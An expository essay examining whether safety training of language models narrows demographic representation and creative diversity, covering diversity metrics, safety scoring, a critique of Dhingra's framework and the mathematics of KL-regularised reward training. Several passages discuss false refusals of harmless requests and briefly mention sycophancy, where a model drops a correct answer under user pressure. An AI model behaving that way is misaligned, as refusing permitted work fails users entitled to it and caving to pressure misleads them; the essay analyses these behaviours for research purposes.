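# How safety training of language models affects demographic representation and creative diversity

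## Safety training, representation and diversity: the terms and how they are measured

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies that release them to the public usually train them to refuse or avoid harmful output, such as instructions for making weapons. This is called safety training. Some researchers argue that it makes the models' answers more alike, with fewer kinds of people in them, and less useful to writers. How far this is true depends largely on how one defines and measures safety, representation and diversity.

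Safety, fair representation and creative diversity place different demands on a model asked for a short story about a family in a rough neighbourhood. A developer concerned only with safety wants the story never to include harmful content, such as a working recipe for the drug that a cousin sells, however the user words the request, whether in another language, as a role-play or with a trick for getting round the rules (a jailbreak). *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) calls this goal robustness and counts any departure from the prescribed behaviour as a failure. Someone concerned with fair representation would read a hundred of these stories and object if the family always belonged to the same ethnic group or always had a son in a gang. A novelist looking for a starting point wants ten plots that differ from each other, preferably including one she would not have thought of.

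These wishes are compatible in principle, because all hundred stories can omit the recipe while their families and plots vary freely. Any conflict must come from the way training produces the behaviour.

### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly published family of models, began training on 6 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). A base model learns roughly how often each continuation occurs in its training text, including offensive ones. Given the story request, it may write a story or continue with a list of more story requests, since both occur on the web.

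Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. The version of Olmo 3 for ordinary chat was trained on about 2.2 million of these prompt-answer pairs. Developers can include safety data at this stage by pairing harmful requests with refusals.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses judgments of which of two answers is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the best-known version, RLHF, into steps. People compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments as a score. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for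 differing too much from the model before this step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. To train for safety, developers include pairs in which the better answer is the less harmful one. Many developers add a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as sums or computer code.

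The raters who compare texts are unrepresentative of the world's population. Casper and colleagues report that about half of the raters in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34, and that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. When raters judge safety by picking the text that breaks no rule, they may come to prefer evasive answers with little content.

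Developers seldom run safety training as a separate stage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, for example, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, combined a general instruction-following set (9,686 training examples) with a safety set (10,796), and fitted one reward model to the mixture. The same score therefore covered both doing what the user asked and avoiding harm.

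Most of the available evidence is hard to interpret because the usual study compares a base model with the fully post-trained model built on it, and the two differ in far more than safety training. Suppose the base model's stories feature six sorts of family and the post-trained model's only two. Safety data might have caused the narrowing, but so might raters who preferred hopeful endings, example answers that all came from the same source (for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, two other AI models generated the fine-tuning answers), or the fixed chat format. Comparing checkpoints stage by stage, as Karouzos and colleagues do, shows at which stage variety falls, but one stage can serve several aims. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same base model on the same data, with the safety examples removed for one of them.

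Many papers use "alignment" to mean all of post-training, so readers can easily take "alignment reduces diversity" to mean "safety reduces diversity". Dhingra names supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation as the techniques that put safety objectives into practice. That is true, but developers also use these techniques to train models in tone, length, politeness and answering the question.

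### Three meanings of demographic representation

In its plainest sense, representation means which groups appear in the output. If the request leaves the family's background open and nearly every story gives them the same one, other groups disappear, which Dhingra calls erasure. A group can also appear often but be represented poorly, for example as the dealers in every story. Dhingra treats such stereotyping as a second way answers become too uniform.

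Representation can also mean whose opinions the output matches. For example, a model's answers about whether a neighbourhood needs more police will be closer to the views of some residents than of others. A model could write stories about people of every background and still give all of them the political views typical of one group, such as Californian graduates.

Representation can also mean how well the model serves each group of users. Someone who writes a story request in African American English, or in a language with little text on the web, may get a refusal or a worse story than a user of standard English gets. This can happen regardless of who appears in the story. The literature mixes these meanings. For example, Dhingra classes reward models' penalties on African American English as linguistic erasure, though the immediate harm is to people who write that way and want a decent answer.

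For opinions there is a fairly exact standard. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for any given prompt, the model is as likely to give each answer as that population is. In symbols,

$$P_M(y \mid x) \approx P_H(y \mid x),$$

where *x* is the question, *y* an answer, *M* the model and *H* the humans. Sorensen and colleagues set this apart from two other aims, presenting the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism) and taking on a particular perspective on request (steerable pluralism). A model may do well on one of these and badly on the others.

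Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the population says yes, 30% say yes with exemptions, and 20% want no change. Total variation distance measures how far a model's answers are from these shares by taking half the sum of the gaps. A model that always answers yes is off by 50, 30 and 20 points, which gives a distance of 0.5. A model that splits its answers evenly among the three options has a distance of about 0.17. This is much closer, but its answers are more varied than the city's, and it still overrepresents opponents by giving them a third of the answers instead of a fifth. More variety therefore doesn't always mean better representation, and when a population mostly agrees, a representative model's answers will hardly vary.

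A model can also match a population's answers overall while matching those of each group within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which picks option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right, so the total variation distance is zero overall but 0.6 for each group.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism has limits. It reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity unless someone first rules out the unacceptable ones. Someone also has to choose the population to match, and a product with users all over the world has no obvious choice. Open-ended requests are harder still, because often nobody has collected the frequencies. The target for the families in the stories would differ depending on whether they should mirror a national census,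 the people who live in rough neighbourhoods, or the fiction already written about them.

### Measuring how much the answers differ

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Researchers sample several answers and compute a score. Here are four answers to the story request, cut down to a sentence each so that the sums fit on a page:

- The family saves up and leaves the street.
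- After years of scrimping, Mum and the boys move away.
- The family saves up and never leaves the street.
- A girl next door teaches her pigeons to race.

A reader would probably say that two of the stories describe the same move in different words, that the one about the family who stay is a different story that reuses their wording, and that the one about pigeons is unrelated.

**Embedding distance.** Sentence-BERT (SBERT) is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A pair of answers has similarity 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

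$$D_{\text{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j),$$

with *K* answers and embeddings *e*. Embeddings are good at topic and weaker on what a small word like "never" does to a sentence, so suppose, rounding for convenience, that the three stories about the family's savings have similarity 1 with each other and 0 with the pigeons. Three of the six pairs then have similarity 1, and the score is 0.5.

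**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" describes how varied a habitat is. One puts the similarities into a square table, divides it by the number of answers, and takes the table's eigenvalues λ, which in a simple case like this one are just the shares of answers in each cluster. The score is

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

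With three answers in one cluster and one in the other, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4 and the Vendi score is about 1.75, meaning that the four answers are as varied as about 1.75 completely different stories. Four identical answers would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of these measures, places the Vendi score in a family whose members can mostly be read as effective numbers of this kind.

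The Vendi score is easier to interpret than an average distance, and it remains more sensitive when variety is high. If a large sample spreads evenly over *m* unrelated stories, the average distance is about 1 − 1/*m*, or 0.5 for two stories, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The average distance rises less at each step, while the Vendi score doubles. Both measures depend entirely on the similarities used to compute them. A reader who counts the family that stays as a separate story would get an average distance of 0.83 and a Vendi score of 2.83 from the same four sentences. And when a study computes the Vendi score from SBERT embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues do, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation, as they point out.

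**Distinct words and phrases.** Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures variety in wording and ignores meaning. It divides the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* words) by the number expected if the same amount of text were drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that long answers don't score lower merely for repeating common words. Karouzos and colleagues average it over runs of one to five words. For single words, the four answers contain 36 words, 25 of them different, and with a large vocabulary the expected number is very nearly 36, so the score is about 0.69. The paraphrase of the move adds eight new words but no new story, while the answer in which the family stays reverses the ending with only one new word, "never". A model with a wide vocabulary and one plot can therefore score very well on EAD, which makes a high score of little use to a novelist looking for different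 plots.

**Contradiction scores.** Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers estimate whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment for each pair of answers, then subtract the average from 1. The two versions of the move roughly entail each other and score +1. Each contradicts the family that stays, which scores −1 both times, and the pigeons are neutral towards everything. The total is −1 over six pairs, so the diversity score is 1.17. A score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other on balance. The measure reflects the "never" that the embeddings missed, but it scores the pigeons as merely neutral. It also suits fiction poorly, because stories about two different families can hardly contradict each other. Even on questions of opinion,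 a high score may mean either a range of views or inconsistent facts. The classifiers were built for single sentences, so longer answers have to be split up. The formula also varies between papers. Janiak and colleagues use only the entailment probability and weight it by embedding similarity, so NLI figures from different papers may not be comparable.

In conference slides on a study of RLHF, Kirk and Mediratta describe EAD as a measure of form, SBERT of topic or content, and NLI of logic. They also separate per-input diversity, which compares several answers to one prompt, from cross-input diversity, which compares answers to different prompts. A model may write four different stories about a rough neighbourhood, then give stories about a farm or a space station the same moral and last line. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and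 colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes diversity in next-token prediction from diversity in finished outputs. A model can spread probability across synonyms at every step and still tell the same story every time. It can also have one uncertain choice early on, such as whether to write about a family or a girl with pigeons, and predict everything after that with near certainty.

All of these scores go up if a model writes nonsense. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using theirs alongside a measure of quality, and Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Where a task has a checkable answer, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity twice, once over all sixteen samples and once over the correct ones. The gap between the two shows how much of a base model's apparent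 variety came from incorrect answers. A short story has no correct answer, so the quality threshold depends on the subjective judgment of a person or another model. Sampling settings also affect the scores. A higher temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to be chosen, generally produces more varied text from any model, so comparisons at different temperatures can mislead.

None of these measures records who is in the stories. If all the families had the same surname and religion, SBERT scores might hardly change. Karouzos and colleagues similarly say of their own results that they can detect that a range of answers has narrowed but cannot tell which perspectives have gone.

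### Scoring safety

Measuring safety requires at least two numbers: harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and false refusal, the share of harmless requests that it declines. Harmful compliance is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on it but is useless. Declining the story request because of the words "rough neighbourhood" would be a false refusal. Janiak and colleagues measure harmful compliance on sets of unsafe prompts and false refusal on ordinary ones. They call the two measures the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, terms taken from login systems.

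The third component of their overall safety score is a harmlessness rating from a larger model acting as judge, whose criteria include privacy, ethics and stereotypes. A model that avoids stereotypes can therefore earn a better safety score, so measures of "safety" and "representation" partly overlap. The judge agreed with human annotators on safety in 98.4% of cases, which suggests the judge is reliable. However, the annotators applied the same written criteria, and Sorensen and colleagues note that judgments of what is safe vary around the world.

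A model also has options besides answering in full and refusing. Dhingra describes safe completion, in which the model writes the scene at the cousin's kitchen table but leaves out the quantities. A simple count of refusals misses this. Janiak and colleagues partly address the problem by separately scoring whether a model that rightly refuses also offers something useful instead.

Refusals also affect diversity scores. Sixteen completely different stories have a Vendi score of 16. If eight of them are replaced with the same sentence of apology, the score falls to about 5.7, even though the remaining eight stories are as different as before. A measured loss of diversity on sensitive prompts may therefore be false refusal counted a second time, which is worth checking before drawing conclusions about the variety of the model's stories.

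### Correlation, side effect and trade-off

If the safer models in a set of released models also give less varied answers, safety and variety are negatively correlated. This does not show that safety training reduces variety, because safer models may have had more post-training of every kind, and some other part of it may have caused the loss. Showing a causal side effect requires changing the safety training, holding the rest fixed, and seeing the variety change. A trade-off is a stronger claim, because it means that safety cannot be increased without losing variety. If a better method gives the same safety and keeps the variety, the earlier loss, even if large, was a side effect rather than a trade-off.

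The Pareto frontier makes this easier to see. Sorensen and colleagues define one model as a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The frontier is the set of models on which no such improvement exists. Here are four imaginary models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Effective number of different stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 60% | 6 |
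| Birch | 90% | 4 |
| Cedar | 90% | 2.5 |
| Elm | 98% | 2 |

Cedar is off the frontier because Birch is just as safe and more varied. A developer who moved from Ash to Cedar lost 3.5 different stories, 1.5 of which they could have kept by choosing Birch. Losing the other two seems necessary for that level of safety, but only when these four models are compared. If somebody builds a fifth model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and still produces six different stories, Ash and Birch will also drop off the frontier, and the loss of those two stories will turn out to have been a side effect of the old method. Elm will stay on the frontier because no other model reaches 98%. One better model is enough to show that a particular loss was avoidable, but showing that a loss is unavoidable requires a reason why no method could do better, or at least many serious attempts that failed.

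Which models are on the frontier also depends on the choice of objectives. Sorensen and colleagues criticize developers for often combining helpfulness and harmlessness and trading one for the other implicitly, through the mixture of training data. Suppose Birch reaches its 90% by also refusing a fifth of harmless requests, while Cedar refuses none of them. If the table included false refusals as a third column, Birch would no longer be an improvement on Cedar, so Cedar would be back on the frontier.

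## The argument that safety and diversity pull in opposite directions

In April 2026 Dhingra made the general case that safety conflicts with representation and creativity. She argues that researchers who work on hallucination, creative writing, social bias and jailbreaks all study how much a model's output varies, but use different words for it and disagree about whether variation is good. She places this work on one axis, from homogeneous output (answers that converge) to heterogeneous output (answers that diverge), and asks whether variation helps or harms in each task. Her paper is conceptual and takes its evidence from other people's studies.

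She sorts tasks into four contexts, one for each word of her title:

| Context | Aim | Variation in the output is | Word in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ("epistemic") | Correct answers and sound reasoning | Bad, because it means errors | Madness |
| Interactional | Usefulness to the user, including new ideas | Good, because it means creativity | Magic |
| Societal | Fair representation | Good, because sameness means erasure or stereotyping | Sin |
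| Safety | Keeping to set limits however the user asks | Bad, because it means the limits gave way | Heaven |

Dhingra allows for exceptions. For instance, recommendations belong to the interactional context, but a user with settled tastes wants similar suggestions. On factual tasks she objects only to variation in meaning, so two programs may look quite different as long as they give the same correct result.

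Rewarding variation is much the same as penalising sameness, so creative use and representation both need variation, while accuracy and safety need convergence. Of the six possible pairs of these four contexts, two have the same need and four conflict.

### The six pairs

Safety and accuracy are compatible aims, and Dhingra points out that standard post-training pursues both at once. She argues that this is why aims that need variation systematically lose out.

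**Representation and creative use** are also compatible, although they need different kinds of variation. Fair representation means covering many groups, while a novelist wants new ideas that suit her. The two can conflict when a model personalises its answers, because recommendations based on a user's inferred background may be stereotypes.

Dhingra gives two examples of conflict between **representation and accuracy**. Models sometimes give culturally different answers to the same question in different languages, and training them to be consistent could remove appropriate differences, such as in what counts as polite at a meal. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age and race avoids stereotypes but can make a diagnosis less accurate, since both may be clinically relevant.

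**Creative use and accuracy** conflict because methods that make a model more factual by suppressing its uncertainty can also make its creative writing less varied. Dhingra adds sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user keeps disagreeing. That example fits her axis awkwardly, since a model that agrees with everybody behaves very uniformly.

She argues that safety and creative use conflict because safety requires output to converge, while creative work benefits when it diverges. She collects evidence of sameness at several levels. Repeated samples from one model return to the same ideas, and models trained independently by different developers give similar answers. Stories with different wording reuse the same plot elements. People who brainstorm with a model end up with ideas more like each other's. She writes that researchers widely attribute these effects to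 "alignment and post-training procedures driven by safety objectives". The studies she collects show that output is uniform, but her claim about the cause rests on this attribution, which does not separate safety from the other aims of post-training.

Safety and representation conflict because convergence in a model's output counts as robustness for safety but as erasure for representation. Dhingra claims that alignment techniques that improve safety can reduce demographic and cultural diversity, meaning the range of groups and values that appear in the output. She also claims that reward models trained for safety penalise dialects such as African American English, which mostly concerns how well a model serves the people who write that way. Her axis is a little too simple for representation, since answers that represent a population that mostly agrees should hardly vary.

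Neither of these last two conflicts follows from the axis alone, since a model can refuse drug recipes and still vary its stories. Refusal training would reduce the variety of the stories only if training on one kind of request changed behaviour on others. Dhingra asserts that it does, writing that training for one objective reshapes the model's entire output distribution and so has consequences in every context. But that is an empirical claim about training, and she deliberately leaves training stages, sampling and prompting out of her framework to concentrate on how people value variation. She also doesn't propose a way to resolve the conflicts, and leaves methods of control to future work.

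### Comparison with "helpful, honest and harmless"

The best-known earlier scheme comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria partly for being "simple and memorable" and considered adding a fourth, "handleable", for a model that accepts correction. Helpfulness corresponds roughly to Dhingra's interactional context, honesty to her factual one and harmlessness to safety. None of the criteria corresponds to her societal context, whose inclusion she presents as an advance.

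She is mostly right about the gap. Askell and colleagues do say that a harmless assistant should not be discriminatory, even through subtext or bias, which covers a good deal of stereotyping, and that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures. But they have no criterion for which groups appear or whose opinions a model matches. Their three criteria (helpful, honest and harmless) apply most naturally to one answer at a time, and erasure can only be seen across many answers. A hundred stories about the same sort of family could each meet all three criteria, and so could ten nearly identical plots, so the criteria protect neither representation nor creative variety.

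Askell and colleagues separate conflicts that arise in serving one person, such as a truth that hurts her feelings, from conflicts between people, such as a request for help with a bomb to use on someone else. They think conflicts in serving one person may be superficial, because helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness might all reduce to acting in that person's interest. Conflicts between people remain, since two people will have at least some incompatible wishes and one model can't be fully aligned with both. Dhingra's conflicts, by contrast, are between properties of the output, so they would arise even if everyone wanted the same things from a model.

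The same group then trained models with RLHF, using the three criteria as a working definition. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the trained models' gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models. This suggests that at least some demographic skew predates post-training, although the correlation doesn't show whether training raised or lowered the overall level of bias.

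### Consistent decisions and uniform answers

The word "homogeneity" covers two different things. When someone asks for a drug recipe in twenty different wordings, safety requires the same decision twenty times. It doesn't require the same sentence of refusal, and it requires nothing at all about the plots of harmless stories. Write *A*(*x*) for the set of acceptable answers to a request *x*. For the recipe, this set contains refusals and safe alternatives, and for the story about a family in a rough neighbourhood it contains every story without a usable recipe. Safety then requires

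$$P_M\big(A(x) \mid x\big) \approx 1 \quad \text{for every wording } x,$$

so nearly all of the model's probability has to fall inside the acceptable set. Output diversity depends on how the model spreads its probability within that set, and the condition leaves this open.

Suppose a model writes a hundred stories and four of them contain a usable recipe. A perfect filter would remove those four and leave the other 96 as they were, so variety would hardly change. Representation could shift a little. If twenty of the hundred stories were about immigrant families, and three of the four removed stories were among them, those families' share would fall from 20% to 17.7%. Rewriting the four stories without the quantities, instead of removing them, would keep the share at 20%. Real training is much cruder than a perfect filter, but in this example, making the responses to this request safe requires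 almost no loss of variety or representation.

Dhingra's example of a user asking how to manage severe chronic pain supports the same conclusion. Her ideal response keeps to verified facts and never suggests a dangerous dose, as accuracy and safety require, while offering a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy, to be useful. One could go further and ask the question ten times, including once in another language and once as a role-play. No answer should contain a dangerous dose, but one might begin with medicines and another with therapy. The answers can fully meet both demands because safety and variety apply to different parts of each answer. Dhingra makes a similar distinction for factual tasks when she accepts differently written programs with the same result, but she doesn't extend it to safety.

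Part of the reason may be that her safety context includes both refusal and what she calls compliance, such as businesses' wish for reproducible answers that fit their brand. If a company's chatbot answers the same question in two different ways, she counts that as a failure. Uniform output is the aim here, and it does conflict with variety. However, a company can impose uniformity on its own customer-service bot without changing the model that novelists use, and doing so has little to do with training a model to avoid harmful output.

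In some cases better representation would even make a model more consistent on safety. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score text in the dialect they call African American Language. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" one reward model scored the refusal higher. When a program converted the texts into the dialect, making the prompt "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to an answer that contained a number. Safety researchers worry about this kind of failure under paraphrase. Mire and colleagues think that a shortage of the dialect in preference data partly explains such errors. If so, adding more of it would serve the dialect's speakers better and make refusals more reliable. The PIN prompt is only one example, though, picked from a list of errors.

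### Requests that bring the demands into real conflict

Dhingra lists role-play among the disguises that should not change a refusal. This is clearly right for the recipe, which is just as dangerous when a character recites it because the quantities still work. Other content is harmful only in some uses.

Suppose the cousin in the story persuades a thirteen-year-old to carry a package across town. A novelist wants the speech to be convincing, so that readers understand why the boy agrees, but a real dealer could copy a convincing speech and use it. A clumsier speech would be safer but worse fiction. A model that always made its villains unpersuasive would reduce this risk, but its stories would lose a whole type of character.

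Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem for representation. A gay writer asks for a scene in which two friends greet each other with a word that used to be only an insult. Someone else sends an identical request to get abuse to post at a neighbour. If, for example, 95 of every hundred people who send it are writing dialogue and five are hostile, a model that complies with probability *c* will on average supply 5*c* pieces of abuse and make 95(1 − *c*) false refusals. No value of *c* brings both to zero. The false refusals fall mostly on the group the insult was aimed at. Blanking out the word would reduce the harm, but the friends would no longer talk like people the writer knows.

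This is a strict trade-off as long as the model has only the text of the request, because better training can't distinguish two people who send the same words. Earlier conversation or a question about what the scene is for could help distinguish them, although a hostile user can lie. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the trade-off is a conflict between people, and they say that harmfulness depends on who is using the assistant, when, and where.

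How much these conflicts matter overall depends on how often such requests come up. They are probably a small share of what people ask a general assistant and a much larger share of what some novelists ask. The conflicts also give no reason for a model to repeat itself when asked for a story about a harmless subject, such as pigeons.

### The studies behind the two central claims

Dhingra's claim that safety training reduces variety more widely therefore rests on the studies she cites. She cites three on safety and creative use, and none of them varied safety training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced output diversity, but they studied models trained on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and about general instructions. Dhingra herself describes the task as summarisation in her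 appendix. Kirk and colleagues propose a trade-off between diversity and performance on unfamiliar inputs, and they leave open whether it is fundamental or a weakness of current methods. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared ChatGPT's essays with people's, which can't isolate the effect of any one part of the model's training. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote more similar essays with an aligned model than with a base model, but those models differ in all of their post-training.

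Her appendix also lists mixed results. In one study, instruction tuning increased variety in wording but reduced variety in meaning. In another, aligned models gave more similar answers across samples but included more perspectives in each answer. Shypula and colleagues found more variety of meaning in preference-tuned models when they counted only valid outputs. Whether post-training as a whole reduces diversity therefore depends partly on how diversity is measured, and what safety training contributes is a further question.

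The sources for safety and representation fit even less well. Dhingra cites Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, for the claim that safety techniques compress demographic and cultural diversity. They fine-tuned models on feedback from different social groups and measured toxicity and emotional awareness, but did not measure variety. They evaluated the models with deterministic sampling, which always picks the most probable next word, so their results can't show how much answers to one prompt differ. Their full title includes the word "trade-offs", and they describe standard training as homogenising people's values. But they conclude that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes", because models became less toxic when training kept every rater's score than when it kept only the majority view.

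That conclusion is limited because keeping the scores of raters who disagree is only one form of inclusion. Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than models trained on men's. Including more people may therefore help or hurt a given safety score, depending on who they are and how developers combine their ratings. Even so, the study provides little evidence that safer training produces narrower output.

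Mire and colleagues support the claim that reward models penalise African American Language, at least for machine-translated text; their results for text written by people were mixed. But Dhingra inaccurately describes these as reward models trained for safety. Mire and colleagues chose 17 models that did well on a general benchmark covering helpfulness as well as safety, and they didn't test whether safety data caused the penalty. Raters who preferred standard English in helpful answers could have produced the same result.

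Dhingra's citations don't support the claim that safety training makes stories less varied and reduces the kinds of people in them, but this doesn't refute her whole argument. Her account of what people want from different tasks doesn't depend on these studies, and neither do the conflicts over the cousin's speech and the slur. Safety training also plausibly narrows output, since developers carry it out with the same methods that reduced diversity in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

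## What the mathematics of training predicts

In much of preference optimisation, including the safety part, developers train a model to score well on a reward while penalising it for changing too much. One can calculate exactly which model would do best under this procedure. The calculation shows when variety should fall and which part of the reward is responsible.

### Reward training with a penalty

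Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for an answer. The reference model is the model as it stood before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to answer *y*. The model in training gives the same answer probability π(*y* | *x*), and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. Training looks for the π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

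The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model found improbable. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence counts. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

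where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r* = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln *Z*, and put this into *J*. The reference model cancels out, leaving

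$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other model does as well as π\*.

Suppose the reference model ends its story about the family in a rough neighbourhood in one of three ways. The family moves away in 50% of stories and stays in 30%, and in the other 20% the plot turns to the girl next door and her pigeons. The reward model scores these endings 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Training changes the shares to 58%, 28% and 14% with β = 1, and to 92%, 7.5% and 0.2% with β = 0.1. If the three endings count as unrelated stories, the Vendi score falls from 2.8 to 2.6 with β = 1 and to 1.3 with β = 0.1. Safety doesn't cause this loss of diversity, because all three endings are harmless.

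Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes *Z* and gives the form that most of the later arguments use:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Training multiplies the odds of one response over another by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward between them. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

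### Close votes and preference collapse

The standard link between raters' votes and a reward model's scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer A to B with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer a hopeful ending to a bleak one, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of a hopeful ending by 1.5^(1/β). If the model starts out writing both endings equally often, β = 1 makes 60% of its endings hopeful, the same as the share of raters who prefer them. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, and 98% of its endings are hopeful.

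The starting point matters too:

| β | Hopeful share if the reference model gives 50% | If it gives 90% | If it gives 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 86% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the optimum is guaranteed to reproduce the reward model's preferences only when β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, which real language models never do. The mismatch remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the trained model almost entirely ignores the minority's preference. With no penalty (β = 0), a 51% majority is enough to cause this. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the answer preferred by a 70% majority makes up more than 99% of the output.

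Xiao and colleagues note that a small β may do less harm than the table suggests, because learned rewards are often inaccurate and dividing them by β may bring them closer to raters' true preferences. They also looked for preference collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled pairs of answers, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the preference probabilities from the reward model were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word makes a text less probable. This makes the finding harder to apply to opinions, which can each be expressed in many texts. A long text in favour of car-free streets may be far less probable than a short one against, but thousands of other texts in favour may make up the difference.

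Whether the output should match the vote is also debatable. A rater who prefers the hopeful ending in one comparison hasn't asked for 60% of all stories to end that way. For a question about public opinion, the split among raters would be a more natural target, provided the raters represent the public.

### Collapse by design

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to reinforcement learning in general. They argue that mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer, often occurs because training has succeeded, since the optimum under common settings has only one peak. More computing power or better data would bring the model closer to that optimum and make it less varied. They describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if two answers start out equally probable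 and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

In GX-Chen and colleagues' second case, several answers earn the same reward, as correct answers to a sum do. The exponential factor is then 1, so the odds between those answers stay as they were in the reference model for every value of β. They count this as a failure too, because they want all good answers to be about equally probable and a rare good answer stays rare. But training has not reduced the diversity among these answers. If the reference model wrote about one sort of family nine times as often as another and both earned the same reward, the skew would come entirely from earlier training.

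When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines which matters more. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and an answer about 6.7 times rarer had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two become equally probable at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the rarer answer became the more probable one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. A small β therefore doesn't always favour the answer that was already common.

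The KL penalty works against collapse, though often too weakly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the aim of maximising average reward, which the KL term only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. Its proof uses the same optimum and shows that no answer with a positive starting probability ever reaches zero. Both claims are correct, but a story with one chance in 10⁴³ of being generated will almost certainly never appear in practice. Some concentration is also useful. For tasks with checkable answers, *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) describes how a moderate shift towards high-reward answers makes a model more reliable, while an aggressive shift confines it to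 a narrow set of answers.

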